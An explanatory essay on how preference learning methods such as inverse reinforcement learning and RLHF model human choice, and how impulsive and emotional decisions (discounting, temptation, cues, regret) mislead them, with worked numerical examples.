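# Human Impulsivity and Emotion in Preference Learning, and the Ethics of Simplified Human Models

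## What preference learning assumes about human choice

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what the person chooses, rates or says. Social networks use it to decide which posts to show, roboticists use it to teach a mechanical arm how to carry a cup of coffee, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. All need a rule that connects wants to behaviour, and the usual rule assumes that people steadily pursue what they want but sometimes make random mistakes. This rule fits some people badly, such as someone who picks cake over fruit for dessert on 70% of evenings and regrets it by the next morning. A system trained only on the evening choices will infer that this person wants cake, and more evenings of data will only increase its confidence.

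### From behaviour to a reward function

A preference learning system tries to learn a reward function, which gives each outcome a number representing how much the person wants it. If r(cake) is higher than r(fruit), the person wants cake more. Engineers like reward functions because a machine can optimise against them. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards the ones that score well. It is hard to write a formula by hand for most things people care about, such as a well-scrambled egg, so researchers try to learn the reward function from people instead.

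Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. An IRL program keeps the candidate reward functions under which the person's sequence of actions would have been optimal. Usually a great many remain, so the paper adds rules of thumb for choosing among them. Russell later illustrated the problem with assuming optimal behaviour on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, an observer who took his moves as optimal would have had to conclude that he wanted to lose.

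Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from human judgments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained simulated robots to score well on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach one robot a backflip, though the researchers thought it unclear how to write a reward function for that movement by hand. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to text at OpenAI. Forty contractors wrote model answers and ranked a language model's outputs. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and the language model was trained against those predictions. Raters preferred the outputs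 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The team acknowledged that this matches a model to the stated preferences of one group of people, mostly its own labelers and researchers.

To infer what a person wants from a click on the better clip or a sequence of moves, preference learning needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's wants and circumstances produce observed behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes this dependence explicit by describing many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The set has two members in a comparison, while in a demonstration it contains every path the person could have shown the robot. Someone who hits a robot's off switch could have let it run, and someone who lined up the shoes by the door could have left them in a heap.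 The human model assigns each possible choice a probability under each candidate reward function, and Bayes' rule uses these probabilities to turn the observed choice into evidence about the reward.

### The Boltzmann model

The rule that Jeon and colleagues use, and that most of the field uses, is the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses better options more often but makes random slips. For two options A and B it reads:

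P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person has a 73% chance of picking A at β = 1 and a 95% chance at β = 3. As β grows without limit, that chance approaches 100%. RLHF researchers call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often one beats the other.

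*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of human choice that leads to the Boltzmann formula. Each option has a fixed reward, but the person perceives that reward plus a random disturbance and chooses whichever option looks better at that moment. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the model gives exactly the Boltzmann formula. Other distributions give slightly different formulas.

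When P(cake over fruit) is 0.7, β(r(cake) − r(fruit)) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference, so the difference is 0.85 if β = 1 but 0.28 if β = 3. Cake has the higher reward for any positive β.

Optimising the fitted reward function may cause a worse problem, because the system picks the highest-scoring option every time instead of reproducing the person's 70/30 split between cake and fruit. A meal planner built on this fit would serve cake every evening. The model treats the fruit evenings as mistakes, even though those are the ones the person is glad about the next day.

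### Why random error cannot explain the cake

Under the formula, error alone cannot explain why a person who wants fruit would choose cake more than half the time. If fruit has the higher reward, r(cake) − r(fruit) is negative, and the chance of cake stays below 50% for every positive β. Making the person more erratic only raises that chance towards 50%.

This does not depend on the exact shape of the curve. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the Boltzmann rule from a short list of axioms, including monotonicity, which requires that the better action always get the higher probability. Pitis offers the axioms as advice for designing artificial agents rather than as a description of people, and the derivation needs at least three options. But monotonicity alone rules out a person who prefers fruit but chooses cake more often. Any random disturbance that affects both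 desserts alike also rules this person out, since it favours cake exactly as often as fruit.

Allowing for extra mistakes makes the estimate worse, because the more random choices the designer assumes, the stronger the person's preference for cake appears. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers completely at random. Under the same assumption, the person in the dessert data chooses at random on 10% of evenings and picks cake on half of those, or 5% of the total. They must then choose cake on about 72% of the remaining evenings to reach the observed 70%, which raises the estimated gap from 0.85 to 0.96.

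A short run of choices can mislead by chance. If someone tossed a coin each night to decide whether to eat cake, they would eat it on at least seven of ten evenings about 17% of the time. The chance of eating it on at least 70 of 100 evenings is roughly 1 in 25,000.

Someone who prefers fruit but usually eats cake must be making systematic errors in favor of cake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days running. If the designer already knows that the commuter wants the shortest walk, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route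 for the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the others. In the dessert example, the designer doesn't know the reward beforehand, so the learned reward function includes the repeated error as a preference for cake.

One could model the lean by adding a term b, a pull towards cake that is not part of what the person wants. With β = 1, we can then infer from the evening choices only that the reward difference plus b equals 0.85. A difference of 0.85 with no pull fits these choices perfectly, but so does a difference of −1 with a pull of 1.85. Separating the two requires information from outside the evening choices, and the person's regret is an obvious source.

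But interpreting regret also requires a human model. Suppose the person, asked on a hundred mornings, says on ninety of them that fruit would have been better. A Boltzmann model fitted to these answers puts fruit 2.2 ahead of cake. Adding judgments from a hundred evenings gives cake 80 of 200 and reduces fruit's lead to about 0.4, which doesn't describe the person at either time of day. The calculation also gives no basis for deciding whether to trust the evening or the morning judgments.

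### Revealed preference

This approach rests on an older idea from economics called revealed preference, which assumes that people's choices show what they want. In Russell's example, someone is offered two pizzas and takes ham and cheese over bubblegum and pineapple. It would be odd to deny that they prefer ham and cheese. The Boltzmann model softens this assumption by allowing that a single choice may be a slip, but it still assumes that what a person chooses most often is what they want most.

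The assumption is more defensible than its critics sometimes allow. People routinely infer what others want from their behaviour, and do so reasonably well. Russell also argues that if behaviour had no connection to preference, the word "preference" would mean nothing. For example, a chess player who resigns whenever there is an obvious win on the board does not, in any useful sense, want to win. He proposes assuming only what he calls "minimal rationality", meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when the choice is obvious.

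The difficulty of Go explains Lee Sedol's losing moves, but difficulty does not obviously explain the cake example. Choosing between two plates takes no calculation, and by Russell's test dessert looks as easy a choice as pizza. If the evening choice is misleading about the person's preferences, there must be another reason. Russell suggests two in the same interview, weakness of will and acts of temper that people later regret.

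### Impulsive and emotional choice

An impulsive choice gives the immediate outcome more weight than the person gives it beforehand or afterwards. This definition compares one person's preferences at different times and leaves open which are right. Choosing cake is impulsive if the person plans on fruit at noon, takes cake at eight and regrets it at breakfast. Someone who plans on cake at noon and is still happy with it at breakfast might produce the same 70% without being impulsive. Psychologists and economists often describe impulsive choice with hyperbolic discounting, a formula under which preferences can reverse as a reward comes near.

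An emotional choice is one shaped by a feeling the person has at the time or expects to have. The definition depends on what moves the person, regardless of timing. Choices are often both emotional and impulsive, as when someone eats cake because the day at work was miserable. But pressing the snooze button half asleep is impulsive and involves hardly any feeling. Buying travel insurance out of dread of future regret is emotional, but the purchase is deliberate and any payoff is months away. An emotional choice also need not be one the person regrets. Someone who drops everything to sit with a grieving friend acts on emotion and may always be glad they did.

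To detect impulsive choice, a system needs to record when each outcome arrives relative to the decision, and it needs judgments made at more than one time. Christiano and colleagues remark in a footnote that their formula leaves out discounting, so it models a person who does not mind when things happen within a clip. This is harmless for two-second clips, but when someone weighs a pleasure tonight against a bad consequence next month, leaving out discounting removes what makes the choice impulsive.

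A system needs some record of a person's state to detect emotional choice. RLHF data rarely include one, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that stressful labelling work may change what raters reward. Their reasoning parallels the cake example. If raters' states vary independently around a stable judgment, the effects average out as labels accumulate. But if strain persists and biases many judgments in the same direction, averaging won't remove the bias, and it will enter the reward function. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet measured the effect.

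### Why designers keep the simple model

People still use the Boltzmann model despite these problems, partly because it is simple. It has one parameter besides the reward function, and designers usually fix that parameter in advance. Fitting the model to comparisons is also routine because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it is logistic regression on reward differences. Jeon and colleagues give a principled defence as well. They argue that if we know only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best option, the Boltzmann rule adds the fewest further assumptions. That condition doesn't hold for the cake eater, because we know more about how they choose.

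The strongest practical reason for using a simple model of human choice is probably that it needs less data. Laidlaw and Dragan explain that the main alternative, training a model to imitate people directly, takes large amounts of behaviour recorded in the same setting, and the result may not work in another. A simple reward function with Boltzmann slips can work from a handful of observations and tends to transfer better. A fuller model of someone's dessert choices would need a discount rate, an effect of mood and some account of how both vary from day to day. Ten evenings of one person's choices are not enough to estimate all of these. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, still argues for more realistic models, but grants that they will probably make learning harder.

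The field remains close to the default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary practice as using a fixed β, which treats every annotator and comparison as equally reliable, and its standard baseline sets β to 1. The paper proposes lowering β wherever a cognitive bias seems likely, but it keeps the Boltzmann formula. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) says that reward learning typically assumes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher. Its own method lets a person neglect some features of a task, but it also keeps the Boltzmann form.

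So the cake eater is still a problem for current research. Can a human model represent impulsive and emotional choices well enough for a system to learn from them? If designers keep the simple model, how does it harm the people whose choices it gets wrong? And is it acceptable to use such a model in systems that affect millions of people who never agreed to its assumptions about what they want?

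## Formal models of impulsive choice

Designers can usually model impulsive choice by keeping the Boltzmann formula and changing the score that goes into it. The usual score for an option, such as cake, is how much the person wants it overall. A model of impulsive choice instead uses how good the option looks to the person at the moment of choosing, so cake can score higher than fruit in the evening and lower at noon. The simplest way to produce this difference is to change how delay reduces the weight of a reward.

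### Discounting and preference reversals

A discount function gives the weight d(t) of a reward that arrives after a delay t. Exponential discounting uses γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so each extra day of waiting reduces the weight by the same fraction. Hyperbolic discounting uses 1/(1+kt), so each extra day reduces the weight by a smaller fraction than the day before. A larger k means steeper discounting.

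Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. If k = 1 per day, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 now, so the person takes the $100. (This k is unrealistically steep for money, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth $3.23 now and the $110 is worth $3.44, so the same person would rather wait. The preference flips when the $100 is nine days off. An exponential discounter's preference never flips, because the extra day always multiplies the later payment's value by γ. Exponential discounting is the only form that rules out such reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a 1955 proof of this result.

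This is enough to explain the cake eater. Suppose cake gives the person a reward of 3 at the table, while fruit gives 1 at the table and another 3.5 the next day. With k = 1 per day, fruit is worth 1 + 3.5/2 = 2.75 at the moment of choosing, slightly less than cake. A day earlier, cake is worth 3/2 = 1.5 and fruit is worth 1/2 + 3.5/3 ≈ 1.67. If β = 3.4, this person eats cake on 70% of evenings but would choose fruit 64% of the time if ordering a day ahead. Without discounting, fruit is worth 4.5 and cake 3. So a person can choose cake most of the time even though fruit gives them more of what they want, which is impossible under the plain Boltzmann model.

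### The gym

When preferences reverse, the modeler also has to specify whether the person anticipates the reversal. Skalse and Abate show why with a small example. Someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). A member can then exercise (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (+30), or go home after all. The discount function is 1/(1+t).

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. The rewards are the same throughout, but the effort is now immediate and so counts in full.

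A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. It spends 1 on the membership, then changes its mind at the gym door and goes home. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would go home, so it never buys the membership, but it would pay up to 1 for a way to commit itself to exercising. A resolute agent sticks to its initial preferences, so it buys the membership and exercises. Under exponential discounting, all three behave identically because they never change their minds.

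In the formal model that Evans and colleagues use, the naive and sophisticated agents differ in one term. Both plan by predicting what they will do later. The naive agent expects its later self to weigh rewards as it does today, while the sophisticated agent expects its later self to discount rewards from that later moment. Skalse and Abate leave open which agent is most like a person. The answer probably varies, even within one person, since someone may correctly predict that they will not go running in January but wrongly predict that they will turn down dessert.

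### Inferring wants from an impulsive agent

A system that learns from such agents needs the probability of each course of action. Skalse and Abate calculate it by putting each agent's own valuations into the Boltzmann formula. The naive agent values buying at 1 and going home at 0, so with β = 1 it buys with probability 0.73. At the gym it values exercising at −1, so it goes home with probability 0.73. The probability that it buys and then goes home is 0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53.

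An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 also values exercising at −1 once inside the gym. But because it discounts consistently, it expects from the start to go home, so it values buying at −1. It buys with probability 0.27 and then goes home with probability 0.73, so the whole sequence has probability 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.20. The same calculation gives the other entries below, if the resolute agent evaluates both steps by their values at the start.

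| Agent | Goes home at once | Buys, then goes home | Buys, then exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Resolute hyperbolic | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The sophisticated agent and the exponential discounter have identical rows. No amount of observation at this gym would tell them apart, even though only the sophisticated agent would pay for help with exercising.

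To apply Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the person's actions under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, a system might infer whether someone cares about being fit by comparing two possible values for the benefits of exercise, 30 and 0, starting with even odds. It then observes the person buy a gym membership and go home.

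This behaviour can raise or lower the system's belief that a person cares about fitness, depending on which human model the system assumes. A naive hyperbolic agent who cares about fitness does this with probability 0.53. One who does not care has no reason to buy and does so only by mistake, with probability 0.27. Under this model, the system's belief that the person cares rises from 50% to 67%. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 does the same with probability 0.20 if they care and 0.27 if they don't, so the belief falls from 50% to 42%.

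A system can also be unsure about the human model and infer both the model and the reward from the data. With a prior of one quarter on each combination of model and reward, one aborted gym visit raises the belief that the person cares about fitness to 58%, and three such visits at different gyms raise it to 80%. Most of the increase goes to the hypothesis of a naive agent who cares about fitness, the only one under which the pattern is likely. For an exponential discounter (β = 1), buying a membership and going home is always a waste of 1, so no combination of discount factor and rewards for exercise and its benefits can raise the probability of that sequence above 0.27.

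Evans and colleagues apply the same rule to a much larger set of hypotheses. Their program infers the person's utilities, the discount rate k, the amount of random error, the person's beliefs about the world, and whether the person is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. They compared its conclusions with those of human judges. With this many unknowns, different combinations can explain the same behavior. For example, a weak wish to be fit combined with mild discounting may predict much the same visits as a strong wish with steep discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data.

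### What a hyperbolic curve measures

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) gives a good reason for caution about treating k, estimated from a questionnaire about money, as a measure of impulsiveness. When participants valued delayed payments, they showed the usual hyperbolic pattern, discounting steeply over short delays and much less steeply over long ones. The study then removed the delay. Instead of $50 in 12 months, participants valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4%, payable at once. Only exponential valuation is correct in this task, and any other answer loses money, but the hyperbolic pattern still appeared to a similar degree.

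The 500 people who did both tasks tended to make similar choices in each (correlation 0.34). In a separate group, those who were confident in their choices discounted almost exponentially. So part of what looks like impatience is probably difficulty with compound arithmetic rather than temptation.

This weakens the cake example less than it might seem to, because choosing a dessert doesn't require compound arithmetic. Enke and colleagues also find that one method avoids the problem. As in the $100 and $110 test, researchers offer the same pair of payments twice, once with the earlier one due immediately and once with both postponed by the same amount of time, and check whether the choice changes. A designer who wants to detect impulsive choice should therefore look for reversals rather than fit a curve to one set of valuations.

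Even a well-estimated discount function leaves out much of what people mean by impulsive. A hyperbolic agent considers all its options and adds up their consequences before acting, whereas an impulsive person may grab the cake before noticing the fruit. Because the function depends only on delay, it discounts a dessert by the same amount whether the person is hungry or full. It also covers only future outcomes, so to model someone's regret at breakfast about last night's dessert, a designer has to add an assumption about how people judge past outcomes.

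### Two systems in one person

A different approach treats an impulse as a conflict between two sets of wants. In Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, a fast and automatic System 1 proposes an action, and a slower, deliberate System 2 can override it at a cost. The person chooses the action a that maximises

r₂(a) − ψ(r₁(a*) − r₁(a)),

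where r₁ and r₂ are the two systems' reward functions, a* is the action System 1 would like best, and ψ sets how hard self-control is. The worked example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 gives the donut 1 and kale 0, while System 2 gives the donut −1 and kale 1. The donut scores −1 overall and kale scores 1 − ψ, so the dieter drinks the kale only if ψ is at most 2.

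Preference reversals occur if System 1 discounts the future more steeply than System 2, even if both discount exponentially, with factors γ₁ and γ₂. When the dieter decides today about tomorrow's snack, discounting weakens the urge for the donut more than the reason to resist it. The dieter then chooses kale for any ψ up to 2γ₂/γ₁, which is 3.3 when γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats the donut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

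Many earlier models of this type dealt with single decisions and had a System 1 that cared only about the present. Peysakhovich extends the idea to sequences of decisions by letting System 1 look ahead too. A "naive" System 1 expects to get its way from the next step onwards, so every step away from the donut feels like losing it and takes effort to enforce. A "sophisticated" System 1 knows that System 2 will intervene later, so it gives up earlier and takes less effort to resist.

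Peysakhovich simulated both versions on a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie, with ψ = 5. Starting from a corner, both dieters took a detour to the kale. The one with the sophisticated System 1 passed one step outside the shortest tempting route, while the one with the naive System 1 stayed much farther from the donut. When they started right beside the donut, they ate it. The snack formula explains why distance matters. At ψ = 5, a dieter chooses the donut when it is within reach, but for a choice between snacks two steps away, the limit on ψ is 2 × (0.99/0.6)² ≈ 5.4, so the dieter chooses kale.

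Ordinary IRL, applied to 50 simulated walks from every starting square, inferred that the dieter likes donuts. It had the true discount rates and plenty of data, but it had only one reward function, which could explain eating the donut at close range only by giving donuts a positive reward. An assistant relying on that result would give the dieter a donut rather than nothing, even though System 2 rates the donut at −1. Two-system IRL, fitted to walks from the kind of agent it assumed, correctly inferred that only System 1 wanted the donut.

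The two-system model that assumed a naive System 1 inferred the wrong preferences from the walks of dieters with a sophisticated System 1, much as ordinary IRL did. Assuming a sophisticated System 1 when the dieter's was naive caused less error, and the inferred preferences were still in the right order. All of these dieters were simulated and followed the assumed rules exactly, so the results show how the inference behaves when a two-system model is true, but not how often one is true. The fitting was also slow because each guess at the rewards required solving a new planning problem. Methods that improve a guess by small steps got stuck on poor answers.

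In this model, even giving in to the donut results from a calculation. System 2 compares the benefit of kale with the cost of self-control and decides that resisting isn't worth it. The model describes a weary dieter fairly well, but it is a poor description of someone who eats the donut absent-mindedly.

### The cost of resisting temptation

Peysakhovich's formula for a single choice has the same form as an older one from economics. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch when thinking about it in the morning but craves a hamburger at noon. They give a value to each menu A, meaning the set of dishes on offer:

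U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u is how good a dish is if the person can commit to it in advance, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 0 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 5. If the hamburger is also available, the person still eats the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger reduces the menu's value to 5 − 3 = 2. If the hamburger's v is 6 instead, the person eats it, and the menu is worth 0.

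Preference learning has difficulty with people who successfully resist temptation. If a system records only a person's lunches, and the person always picks the vegetarian dish, the data give no sign that adding a hamburger to the menu does any harm. The evidence of harm is in an earlier choice, when the person walks past a mixed restaurant to reach a vegetarian one. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) count the ability to represent this struggle as an advantage over models in which preferences change with time, since those leave no room for self-control. In those models, the naive gym member wants to exercise and later doesn't, but never has to fight the urge to go home.

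The model gets its simplicity from an axiom called set betweenness. If one menu is at least as good as another, a menu that combines them must rank between the two. Only the most tempting dish therefore matters, so a trolley with six cakes is no harder to resist than one with only the most tempting of them. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might accumulate instead, and *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that their axiom excludes forms of temptation that may matter in applications. The model also assumes that people know in the morning exactly how strong a craving will be at noon. This may be unrealistic, since people who shop for groceries after a large meal may underestimate how hungry they will be later.

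### Choices triggered by cues

In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) model a person who, unlike the agents described so far, sometimes acts without considering the alternatives. They assume that addicts often use a substance by mistake, that experience makes addicts sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this weakness and try to manage it. A cue can push the person into a "hot" mode, in which they consume the substance regardless of their preferences. In the "cold" mode, they consider all the options and how today's choice will affect their chance of entering the hot mode later.

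A choice made in the hot mode carries no information about what the person wants, so a preference learner should ignore it. Suppose the waiter wheels a dessert trolley past the table on 60% of evenings, and the sight of it always makes the diner take cake. On the other evenings, the diner thinks about the choice and picks cake 25% of the time. Overall, the diner takes cake on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of evenings. With β = 1, the choices on evenings without the trolley imply that the utility of fruit is 1.1 higher than that of cake.

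Unlike random slips, hot-mode choices all favour the same option, so a diner who prefers fruit can still eat cake most of the time. But choosing cake 70% of the time would also fit a diner who simply likes cake. A record of when the trolley came past would help if the designer already had grounds to treat the trolley as a trigger, since it might just as well remind the diner of something they enjoy. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* extends the idea to risky and social choices, and testing its model fully also requires data other than choices.

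The hot mode is a crude switch that doesn't allow for partial resistance or second thoughts partway through an act. Calling addictive use a mistake also does not fit everyone. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* mentions addicts who would choose to remain addicts, but who would have chosen never to become addicted if asked beforehand. In such people, the preference itself has changed.

### The host and the bowl of chips

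*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an online platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The paper introduces the model with a story about a well-meaning party host who sees a guest absent-mindedly empty a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest empties it again while wishing that someone would take it away.

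The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item has a probability p of appealing to System 1, and if it does, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The paper calls p the content's "moreishness". System 2 gets an average value v from each item while its interest lasts, and that interest continues after each item with probability q. For each item, the user gives up the value W they could have gained by doing something else. System 2 decides whether to visit at all, knowing how System 1 behaves.

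A visit therefore has two phases. During the first, System 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average and yields v − W per item. In the second phase System 2 has had enough but System 1 keeps scrolling, for p/(1−p) items on average, at a loss of W each. If the user visits, the expected totals are:

Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

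If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that gradually makes its content more moreish. Visits triple in length, and then the user abruptly quits, which they compare to an addict going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises time on the platform always leaves the user with zero net value.

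The platform could also have made visits longer by improving its content. If p stays at 0 and q rises from one half to two thirds, the user again views three items per visit, but the net value is 6, compared with 3 at p = 0.5 with the original content. The average visit length is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot tell from it whether visits are longer because of impulse or because of better content.

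Moreish content is not necessarily bad, since content that grips System 1 may also be more enjoyable for System 2. Suppose an item's value v rises with its moreishness p as v = 3 + 2p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, with a net value of 5, compared with 4 at p = 0. Beyond that point, longer visits make the user worse off, and a platform that maximises visit length raises p to 0.88, where the net value is again zero.

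Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the content with the longest visits is not the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content, or hold their interest longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They also prove that maximising visit length comes close to maximising the user's value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. This gives some support to platforms that rely on behavioural data, but only when their content meets those conditions, and platforms cannot tell from visit lengths alone whether it does.

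The paper suggests three ways for a platform to gather further evidence. The platform can ask users how satisfied they are after visits of different lengths. In the model, longer visits always go with lower value if p is greater than q and an item is worth less than twice the alternative use of the time. The platform can also count how many people come back, since moreish content may lengthen visits while driving some users away. Or it can insert a suggested break into the feed. Users who are still interested will carry on after the break, while those kept there only by System 1 get a chance to leave, so a large drop in viewing is a sign of moreish content.

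All this assumes that System 2's wants are the person's real ones, which Kleinberg and colleagues adopt as a perspective rather than argue for. In their model, System 1 acts only once a visit has begun, and it acts without considering the alternatives. System 2 decides whether to open the app, so the model leaves out people who reach for the phone without deciding to. The model also treats users as unchanging, although habits may play a large part in overuse, and a user may no longer have the same p after the platform has trained them for a year.

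## Formal models of emotional choice

Someone receives a curt email from a colleague and considers sending a sharp reply. Emotion can affect this choice in several ways, and each needs a different change to the human model. The recipient may want the satisfaction of telling the colleague off, which makes a feeling part of the outcome. They may hold back because they expect to feel guilty tomorrow. Anger may make them care less about the colleague's feelings than they did an hour ago, which changes the weights on outcomes while the anger lasts. The anger is also evidence that the recipient cares about respectful treatment, since they probably would not be angry otherwise.

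A feeling that is part of the outcome is the easiest to model, because the designer can add it to the reward function. If the satisfaction of replying counts for 3 and the damage to the working relationship counts for −5, sending scores −2, and the Boltzmann formula works as before. But the feeling is hard to measure. A system that records only emails and their consequences at work misses the satisfaction, so it will infer that the sender cares less about the relationship than they do.

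### Expected regret

Economists have developed detailed models of one expected feeling, regret. David Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) argues that money alone may not describe an outcome, because a person who learns that another option would have been better may also feel a loss. Such a person may give up some money to avoid that feeling. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory in the same year. In their formula, an option that yields x when the rejected option would have yielded y has the value

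m = x + R(x − y).

Here x and y are the values of the outcomes to the person, before any comparison between them. R is negative (regret) when the person's choice turns out worse than the alternative would have, and positive (rejoicing) when it turns out better. The person chooses the option with the higher expected m.

For example, a traveller faces a 5% chance of losing 10 and can insure against it for 1. Without regret, going uninsured has the better expected value, at −0.5 against −1. Suppose that regret subtracts a further 0.2 times the square of the shortfall, and that there is no rejoicing. An uninsured traveller who suffers the loss is 9 worse off than with insurance, so regret subtracts 16.2. An insured traveller who suffers no loss is 1 worse off than without insurance, so regret subtracts 0.2. The expected values become −1.31 uninsured and −1.19 insured, so insurance is now slightly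 better. A preference learner with no regret term would have to put the loss at 22.4, more than twice its actual size, to match this traveller's choices.

The result depends on regret growing faster than the shortfall. If regret were proportional to the shortfall, it would multiply every difference between two options by the same factor, and the traveller would look like someone without regret who had a higher β. Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026), in *Regret in Games*, describe the equivalence between linear regret and expected utility as a basic result of the earlier theory, and show that the equivalence fails in a wider class of situations, including some with only one decision maker.

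With squared regret, there may be no reward function that fits the person's choices. Consider three bets on a race in which each of three horses is equally likely to win:

| Bet | Red wins | Blue wins | Green wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing A over B leaves a person 1 worse off if Red or Blue wins, while choosing B over A leaves them 2 worse off if Green wins. Two regrets of 0.2 add up to less than one of 0.8, so the person prefers A. The same reasoning makes them prefer B to C and C to A, a cycle that can't be produced by giving each option a single reward value.

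Regret also depends on what people find out afterwards. In an example from Battigalli and colleagues, Bob has a job offer from an agency and asks for more time to decide. The chance that he could get a better job elsewhere is between 75% and 86%. If the agency refuses, he must take or reject the offer without knowing whether the better job exists. If he would find out even after taking the agency's job, and cares enough about regret, he would reject the offer, so the agency gives him more time. If he would never find out after taking the job, he would take it, so the agency refuses his request. The salaries and the odds are the same in both cases. A preference learner would therefore draw the wrong conclusions from a record of accepted and rejected offers unless the record also showed what each person expected to learn.

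The experimental support for regret theory is less clear than its mathematics. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, who measured the theory's utility and regret functions, discuss the criticism that much of the early evidence was due to event-splitting, an effect unrelated to regret. In event-splitting, people tend to give an outcome more weight when its description divides it into separate events.

### Feelings that change the weights

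Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, calls hunger, pain, craving, anger and similar states "visceral factors". They feel good or bad in themselves (usually bad), and they change how much a person wants particular things. Loewenstein adds them to the utility function:

U = Σₜ u(xₜ, aₜ, t)

Here xₜ is what the person consumes or does at time t, and aₜ is the level of each visceral factor at that time. Loewenstein argues that treating anger as a change of taste would hide important differences. Anger comes and goes quickly, depends predictably on circumstances, and doesn't mean the person has permanently changed.

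Loewenstein tentatively proposes that as a visceral factor gets stronger, the value people act on moves further from the value they consider to be in their own interest. Visceral factors that people only expect to feel later have little of this effect. People also underestimate how strongly such factors will influence them, and later forget how strongly they did. This forgetting is a problem for a designer who plans to ask people about past choices, because someone who sent a sharp email may not understand a week later why they sent it.

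The model works best at moderate intensities. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly go home early, but nobody decides to fall asleep at the wheel. At that extreme there is no choice for a utility function to explain, much as in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode.

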